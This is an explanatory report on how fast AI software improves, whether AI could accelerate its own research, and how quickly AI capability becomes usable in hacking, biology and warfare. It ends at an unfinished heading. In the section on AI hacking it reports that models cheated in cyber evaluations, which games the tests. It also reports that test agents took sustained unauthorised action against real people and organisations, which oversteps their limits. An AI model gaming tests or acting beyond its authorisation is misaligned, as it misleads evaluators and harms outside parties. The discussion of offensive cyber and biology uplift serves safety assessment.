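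- In 2022 developers learned to divide their computing better between larger models and more training data. Earlier advice, from 2020, had put too much of it into size. Researchers call this change the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling.

In experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At the scale of 2017 models, the estimated gap was about 77-fold. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives an estimated 352-fold gain from the first Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla scaling. All the other improvements together multiply the gain by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

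The two innovations account for 88 per cent of that total, measured in logarithms so that each doubling counts equally. In an earlier version of the study, which extended the trend to the largest computing budgets of 2025, the share was 91 per cent.

An invented case shows why such gains are hard to divide between software and hardware. Suppose a new training method halves the computing needed for a model with a budget of one unit. Each time the budget grows tenfold, the saving doubles:

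| Computing budget (units) | Saving over the old method | Computing the old method would need (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 |
| 10 | 4-fold | 40 |
| 100 | 8-fold | 800 |
| 1,000 | 16-fold | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 32-fold | 320,000 |

A laboratory that adopts the method and raises its budget from 1 to 10,000 units gets a model that would have required 320,000 units with the old method. The new method alone would have given a factor of 2, and the larger budget alone a factor of 10,000. The product of these is 20,000, so the laboratory gets the remaining factor of 16 only by doing both. Crediting that factor to either software or hardware would be arbitrary.

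At 4.1-fold growth a year, the laboratory would reach 10,000 units after about six and a half years. An analyst who compared its models with the old method would see efficiency double every 20 months, even though nobody had invented anything since the first day. At a laboratory whose budget stayed at one unit, efficiency would double only once.

The numbers for real models are similar. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the latest Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.2. The same models' advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison.

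Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, of about 10¹⁶ calculations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. At that scale, hardware may therefore have improved faster than software. If most software gains depend on scale, a limit on computing, whether from a chip shortage or regulation, would also slow algorithmic progress.

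The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, and Ho objects to drawing conclusions from them about models trained with up to 10²³. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in how the two designs scale is off by 25 per cent in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that researchers have spent far less effort on training large LSTMs well, so better-tuned ones might narrow the gap.

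### How much comes from better data?

Ho doubts that better algorithms can explain gains as fast as tenfold a year. The models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but not enough to make a millionfold gain plausible. He thinks most of the improvement may come from better training data, an argument he credits mainly to the researcher Beren Millidge.

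Early language models learned from largely unsorted web pages. Developers now filter the text, adjust the mix of subjects and add material that other AI models have written for training. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Better data would also explain why models kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, when training compute grew little. Innovations that depend on scale can't easily explain that, since their gains grow only when training compute does. The two explanations can both be true, because better data may help large models more than small ones.

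Direct comparisons of data sets suggest smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 study in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The study reports a tenfold gain for its own new collection. That is far less than a millionfold, although the study compared web text, not the specially written material developers now use.

The largest reductions in computing come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT and took only 3 per cent as much computing to train. Distillation can't explain all the progress, because some researchers have tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast improvement.

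Distillation also saves computing only for later developers. If training BERT took 100 units of computing, a later developer could use it to train DistilBERT, which comes close to BERT's performance, with 3 units. Comparing the two models gives a 33-fold gain in software efficiency, but nobody could have trained DistilBERT that way until BERT existed.

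## Why might software improve faster than hardware, and what slows it?

AI software has probably improved faster than the price-performance of AI hardware, but most textbook algorithms have improved more slowly than processors. An explanation of software's speed has to fit both results. Grace (2015) lists observers' reasons for expecting sudden leaps in AI: a single insight can matter a great deal, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, intelligence may rest on a few simple ideas, and AI systems might speed up their own development.

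### Cheap copies, quick tests and single insights

An air force that wants better fighters has to build or refit each aircraft, but a company can send an improved program to every customer the same day. Software improvements can therefore spread faster, though this doesn't mean they are made more often. Large AI models also depend on data centres, which need land, power and local consent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

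Quick testing affects the rate of improvement more directly. A programmer can change a routine, run it and see the result within hours, whereas aircraft engineers may wait years for a prototype to fly. More attempts in a year should mean more successes. But this advantage shrinks when a test takes a lot of time and computing. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, and the largest models take months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a public product, rather than on final training runs.

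Single insights have brought large gains in both software and physics. Kadane's method did so for searching a list of numbers. Nuclear fission multiplied the energy in a kilogram of explosive by thousands, and Grace estimates that a new class of superconductors, discovered in 1986, gave roughly 150 years' worth of progress in working temperature at once. But insights in software may be easier to put into use. A programmer can use a published algorithm straight away, while the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories and materials.

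The last argument is that software has fewer physical limits. A program has no weight and can't overheat, although the chips that run it can. Software still has mathematical limits, which many textbook algorithms have already reached. Chip capacity also limits gains, so if a routine already uses half of it, programmers can at most double the routine's speed.

Nobody knows how far AI software is from its limits. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that it has a lot of room to improve. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, but presumably not the most intelligent one possible. The first AI systems able to do all AI research will also probably need far more computing to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that better methods could reduce the amount. These are reasonable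 grounds for thinking that software could improve a lot, but they give little indication of how fast.

### How connected parts slow improvement

Basnet and Magee offer a more general explanation of why some technologies improve faster than others. In their model, inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. If each existing idea is paired with one other every year, and a quarter of the pairs yield something new, the pool of ideas grows by 12.5 per cent a year. But a fixed set of basic ideas allows a limited number of combinations (31 for five ideas, more than a million for 20), so growth stalls unless science keeps supplying new basic ideas.

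Every technology draws on the same pool, so the pool can't explain why chips improve faster than engines. Two properties of the technology itself do that in the model:

k = K × A / d

Here K is the yearly growth rate of the pool of ideas, and A measures how strongly performance responds to changes in a basic design variable such as size. The interaction parameter d is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including the part itself.

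Chips have a high A. If engineers make every feature of a chip 10 per cent smaller, signals travel shorter distances and more transistors fit into the same space. Calculations per second per cubic centimetre rise with the cube of the change, or by about 37 per cent, so A is 3. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. A furnace 10 per cent larger in every direction has about 10 per cent more capacity per dollar, so A is 1.

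An invented example shows the effect of d. Suppose engineers redesign a part at random, and the new version is equally likely to cost anything between zero and the original price. They keep the change only if every part it affects becomes cheaper. The model itself only requires the whole product to become cheaper, but the pattern is the same. Suppose also that they work on two products, one in which each part can be changed alone, so d is 1, and another in which changing a part forces them to redesign two more, so d is 3.

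| Current cost of each part, compared with the original | Chance of success, d = 1 | Chance of success, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| One tenth | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Both products get harder to improve, but the connected one gets harder much faster. Over many attempts, the first product's performance (d = 1) grows roughly in proportion to the number of ideas tried, while the connected product's performance (d = 3) grows roughly with the cube root of that number. A thousandfold increase in ideas therefore makes the first product about 1,000 times better and the connected one about ten times better. If the pool doubles every two years and A is 1 for both, the first product's performance doubles every two years and the connected one's every six.

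Machines that carry power tend to have a high d for reasons engineers can't design away. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, pointed out that a part that sends power and a part that receives it must match, so neither can change alone. Designers also use one part for several jobs to save space and weight, and they have to deal with side effects such as waste heat and corrosion. Chips mainly handle information, which makes them easier to divide into independent parts.

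The evidence for the model is limited. In one set of measurements, chips improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Basnet and Magee estimate that A is three to four times as high for chips as for engines, so fewer interactions would have to account for the remaining factor of about two. But the patent-based estimates of Singh and colleagues make chips only 2.6 times as fast as engines, which is less than the difference in A alone would predict. Basnet and Magee accept that two technologies aren't a proper test of scaling and suggest comparing at least ten. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017), the first empirical study of whether interactions slow improvement, tests the other half of the formula with patent data and reports that the results support the model.

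### Can programmers change one part at a time?

Software seems at first to fit this explanation well. Its parts exchange only information, so a programmer can replace a sorting routine without changing the rest of the program, as long as the new routine accepts and returns lists in the same form. For a change like this, d is close to 1.

Large programs are often less tidy. If hundreds of routines read dates from the same database, changing how it stores dates may break them all. Distance and cost limit how many parts of a machine touch each other, but a programmer can make any routine depend on any other. Keeping the parts separate takes discipline, and a program that many people have altered over the years may have a higher d than an engine.

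AI models are even harder to divide into parts, because training adjusts all of a model's internal numbers together. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements to these models overlap, so several together save less than their separate savings would suggest. Basnet and Magee's formula therefore seems to fit a single routine better than a large software system. Without measured values of d for large programs, the formula can't explain why programs might improve faster than chips as well as it explains why chips improve faster than engines.

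Basnet and Magee also conclude that effort within a field matters little to its rate of improvement. They rely on a finding by Benson and Magee that fields with more patents don't improve faster. If this held without exception, putting millions of AI researchers to work on AI software would speed up its improvement very little. But comparing fields where effort has grown gradually gives only weak evidence about what would happen if effort in one field suddenly multiplied.

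### AI systems that improve AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Writers now call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about whether the term covers any AI help with AI research or only full automation. Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that keeps speeding up without additional human researchers or chips.

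AI could speed up software progress by greatly expanding the research workforce. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought assumed that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. Its rough guess is that if each copy could do a researcher's job, efficiency might double every month or two.

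What happens after that depends on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far. Its simplest example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The table compares a case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with one in which it needs one and a half times as many:

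| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (three times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. Progress slows in the first because the difficulty triples while the workforce only doubles, but accelerates in the second because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

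The general rule follows from the definition of r. One doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and twice as many researchers are now doing the work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

- If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer. Starting from 30 days, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes 30 days.
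- If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so 30 days becomes 19, then 12, then 7.6.

The accelerating cases can't continue forever. The doubling times on the right of the table add up to eight months, by which point the software would be infinitely efficient. In reality, r would fall below 1 as the software approached its limits. Even in the fading case, with an r of 0.7, the software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

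### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human work by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of effort. Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a central value of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. For textbook algorithms, Forethought made its own rough estimate of about 4, based on the median algorithm improving by 28 per cent a year on very large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year.

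| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Textbook algorithms | about 4 |

Forethought then adjusted these figures by judgement. It raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, giving a best guess of about 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stops growing. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take 71 per cent as long. The range therefore includes both rapid fading and rapid acceleration, and Forethought's view that acceleration is fairly likely depends heavily on the adjustments.

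On the same measure, a doubling of research has apparently produced more progress in chips than in most kinds of software. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI from 2006 to 2022, though both may be too high. Software is still more suitable for fast feedback, because AI systems can use a better algorithm at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

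### Computing power and training time

All the historical estimates of r come from periods when researchers had more computing every year. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments, and some of the biggest AI innovations save much more computing at large scale. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore run out of useful ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms make no difference until developers get more computing. They add that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because they expected more computing, and might have found other methods if they hadn't expected it.

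Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. AI researchers might catch more mistakes before an experiment starts, stop failed experiments earlier and concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. These are plausible ways to save computing, but nobody has shown how far they could replace it. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to estimate how well one can substitute for the other, but its results were inconclusive.

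Training time is a separate obstacle. If every new generation of AI systems takes months to train, even a large workforce can't produce one every week. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, but each generation would then improve less than it otherwise could. With methods 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

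AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, split equally between two processes, and AI researchers make one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total falls only to about 50 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the part that AI can't improve. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, so capability might accelerate in programming and mathematics but not much elsewhere.

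### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and followed one extra point around the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes AI research more productive by some percentage. This is the least certain number.
2. More research effort improves algorithms. Both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had been tripling every year, so a 1 per cent rise in effort eventually gives about a 1 per cent rise in efficiency. In Forethought's terms, r is 1.
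3. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

The loop sustains itself if the extra point eventually produces at least one more. For that to happen, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, since 15 times 0.065 is roughly 1.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Staff at Anthropic estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, one extra point would lead to a little under 0.6 of a further point, which would lead to about a third of a point, and the gains would keep shrinking towards zero.

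The true figure could be even lower than 9 per cent, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the real gain was twofold, the figure is about 4 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing as models take on more of the work. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to 11 per cent if r were 1.4, the value for image recognition. If r were 2, it would fall to about 8 per cent, which is below the present estimate.

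The calculation therefore gives some reason to think that feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. In a METR (2026) note, two of the researchers who did the study describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which AI companies can spend on more chips. That would strengthen the feedback.

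### What the AI companies report

The companies' own figures show that their researchers' work is changing rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's staff used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied by hand, and that by 2025–2026 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first release of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

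OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) shows an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

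These numbers mostly measure activity. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a company may spend $600 a day on agents before it knows what they are worth. One of Anthropic's figures comes closer to measuring research ability. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers about how to proceed with AI research 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

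Code output has increased much more than the pace of progress in the resulting models. METR's central estimate is that even at Anthropic, the pace of progress has a little less than doubled.

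## How quickly does AI capability become a usable weapon and spread?

For a better AI model to give an army or a criminal gang a better weapon, someone has to make it work against an opponent and then put it into regular service with trained users. Armed forces call this last stage fielding. How long the whole process takes depends largely on how much physical work is needed for the program to have its effect. A cyberattack needs almost none, because the software is the weapon.

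### Measuring AI's skill at hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Like METR, it estimates a time horizon from how long tasks take skilled people, but it uses only cybersecurity tasks and focuses on an 80 per cent success rate. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, has a time horizon of 16 minutes at the 80 per cent success rate.

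In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in April, scored well above both trends.

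AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI lifted its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

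That limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what an attacker could do by paying for more computing. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In later work, AISI found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, again at 80 per cent success. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of tasks and experts, but it is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because Lyptus and AISI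 both followed METR's approach.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Real attackers usually have to exploit many weaknesses in turn. To test whether models can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

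AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first complete attack by an AI model. The table adds the results that AISI published a few weeks later:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

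By July, the two most reliable models were completing the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, according to a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

The two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model's hacking skill can rise noticeably without the release of a new model. The first version failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, while the later version completed it in three of ten attempts. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

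These simulations are easier than most real targets. AISI put no defenders or defensive software in the network and did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure a route to full control existed and gave every model initial access. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

Models have done less well against defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on a set of public test networks that includes decoys to catch intruders. The systems completed a fair share of the attacks, but they missed hidden entry points, gave inconsistent results between runs, fell for decoys and left warning signs for defenders. The paper concluded in June that existing systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". This was before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and at the pace AISI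 measured, such a conclusion can become outdated within months.

Test scores can also be too high. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so a completed task doesn't always prove the skill it was meant to measure.

AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations in 2026. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

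### When someone has to do the laboratory work

People can use an AI model to learn a laboratory procedure, but they still have to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference the model's help makes. The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

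All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

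The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the trial had only nine successes in total, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. But 73 of the 77 participants who had AI failed, which is much better evidence that it didn't turn novices into competent virologists.

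Partial results were more favourable to AI:

- 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it.
- Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

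Participants' activity records suggest why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would struggle to notice these errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text.

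The same kind of help makes a large difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement, which seems to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Only one test, which asked for long written answers about viruses, showed no clear benefit.

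AISI has reported more worrying results. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a plan is more like the screen-based tests than the trial, but AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

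The trial's models are also old by AI standards. Most dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Since then, the best models' 50 per cent horizon on METR's software tasks has grown from about two hours to about a working week. Newer models might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, one of the main obstacles, but they can't practise sterile technique for a novice. Hong and colleagues also provided a working laboratory and its supplies, which anyone acting alone would first have to obtain.

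### From the laboratory to the armed forces

A physical weapon can go from scientific discovery to use in less than a decade. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb six years and seven months later, in July 1945, and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks after the test. The Manhattan Project had wartime priority, a huge budget and a government willing to build factories before it knew which method of making bomb material would work.

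American weapons programmes now usually take longer than that. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measures the time from the start of a programme to initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon in a basic but useful form and can operate and maintain it.

| Major American programmes | Number | Average time |
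|---|---|---|
| Already in service | 43 | 132 months |
| Not yet in service, by current plans | 17 | 149 months |

The first atomic bomb came 79 months after the discovery of fission, about 60 per cent of the average time for a completed programme. The difference is larger than these figures suggest, because a modern programme normally starts long after the underlying scientific discovery. The average for unfinished programmes will probably rise, because it leaves out six delayed programmes that have yet to set a new date, and others have postponed important tests without changing their final deadline.

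These are the Defense Department's most expensive projects, so they don't represent everything it buys. The department also has a faster route for prototyping and fielding that is supposed to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with technology that wasn't ready. The F-15EX fighter, which began with proven technology, reached full production within five years. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from inventing and building a weapon at the same time.

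GAO also blames the practice of fixing detailed requirements years before a weapon enters service. This does the most harm where technology changes quickly. If the price-performance of computer hardware doubles every two years, a computer chosen at the start of a 132-month programme will offer about one forty-fifth as much computation per dollar as a new one when the weapon is ready. In June 2026 GAO warned that such investments could be obsolete before they reached the field, because commercial technology cycles last only months.

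Military software can also take many years to develop. The US Space Force's new control system for GPS satellites, which is mostly software, had spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion when, in late 2025, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was neglecting user feedback, which left a growing list of unsolved problems.

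### Updating what is already in service

Software has a clearer advantage once a system is in service. Since 2017, the US military has been developing Maven, a system that helps its staff find and process targets. Maven long relied on computer vision, which recognises objects in images. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an American intelligence official who said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

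If the official is right, the military gained a fivefold increase by adding a model that a company had developed mainly for other customers, without having to design a new system or replace any weapons. But the number of attacks may not have risen as much. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day, far fewer than 5,000. Aircraft, munitions, intelligence or political decisions probably limited the campaign's pace more than target processing did. Steckler adds that the strikes brought little strategic success.

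Small drones combine quick software changes with cheap hardware. Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers often say they revise their drones within weeks or a few months as Russian jamming changes. These are wartime impressions, not measured averages like GAO's, but the difference between a few months and 11 years is too large for imprecision to explain.

Steckler describes several changes that Ukrainian and Russian forces have made:

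- Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some units connect the two with a long optical fibre.
- Other drones carry software that keeps them heading for a chosen target after the link fails. One Ukrainian company supplies a module for this at about $300 per drone.
- Drones that can't rely on satellite navigation steer by cameras or motion sensors.

AI-assisted navigation has reportedly raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remain imprecise. American weapons have had automatic target recognition and similar guidance for decades, but the war has made this technology cheap enough to put on huge numbers of drones.

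A short revision cycle also doesn't mean that capability grows as fast. Many revisions only restore what the enemy's last change took away. If jamming stops half of an army's drones and a software update gets them flying again, the army has completed a revision but is no better off than before the jamming began. GAO's figures measure how long a new weapon takes to arrive, while the Ukrainian figures measure how quickly an existing weapon can be adapted. Drones are clearly faster to adapt, but the comparison doesn't show how long a new type of drone would take to develop.

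### Why better models reach drones slowly

AI progress in large data centres carries over only partly to small drones. A drone has to carry its computer and the power to run it, so designers use smaller models. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that can run on these computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene reach decisions too slowly for combat. Heavier computers would help, but they would make a cheap, expendable drone larger and more expensive.

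A shortage of training data is another problem. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of recordings from the places where its cars operate, yet its cars still sometimes need advice from people. Armies have no comparable recordings of unfamiliar battlefields, where the enemy also tries to mislead the sensors. In one test, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Every uncrewed system in use in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot.

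Engineers may solve these problems, but Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies seven kinds of barrier in the American military besides technical ones: culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration with other systems, and oversight. He uses the Army's physical fitness test to illustrate how slowly the institution changes. The Army began work on a replacement in 2013 and settled on the final version in June 2025. It has also been trying to pair helicopters with drones since 2006, an effort he describes as two decades of stagnation.

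Steckler draws on the adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. According to Horowitz, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on its money and on how much it has to reorganise to use the technology at scale. Adding Claude to Maven fits the theory well, since the staff were already doing the same job with the same system. Using large numbers of autonomous drones would require new units, training, tactics and supply chains, so better software would remove only one of the obstacles.

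The theory also suggests that small groups could adopt AI hacking tools faster than armed forces adopt AI weapons. A criminal gang has few procedures to rewrite and needs no approval from a procurement office. It may have less money, but an attack that consists of running a program doesn't cost much.

War can lower many of the barriers. Steckler expects that a major war with a country such as China would bring money, political support and faster approvals. But it wouldn't immediately provide replacements for the Chinese parts in many drones, or the factories to build drones in very large numbers. He also wants to keep some barriers, especially testing and human responsibility for the use of force. Soldiers won't rely on a system they distrust, so removing tests to save time could slow adoption.

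His evidence comes mostly from interviews and examples in one country's armed forces, which have faced no threat to their country's survival for decades. Ukraine's experience suggests that organisations can change much faster when they have to.

### Five nuclear powers in 19 years

Fielding is about how quickly the first holder can use a capability. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, may matter as much. Nuclear weapons spread slowly:

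| Country | First nuclear test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 |

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union the design of Fat Man, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. British scientists had worked on the project. Such knowledge could prevent design mistakes, but both countries still needed years to build the reactors and chemical plants that produce plutonium.

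The dates also reflect what governments wanted. Many countries that could have built a nuclear bomb never did. France and China committed to building one only in the mid-1950s, so counting from 1945 makes the technical difficulty look greater than it was.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

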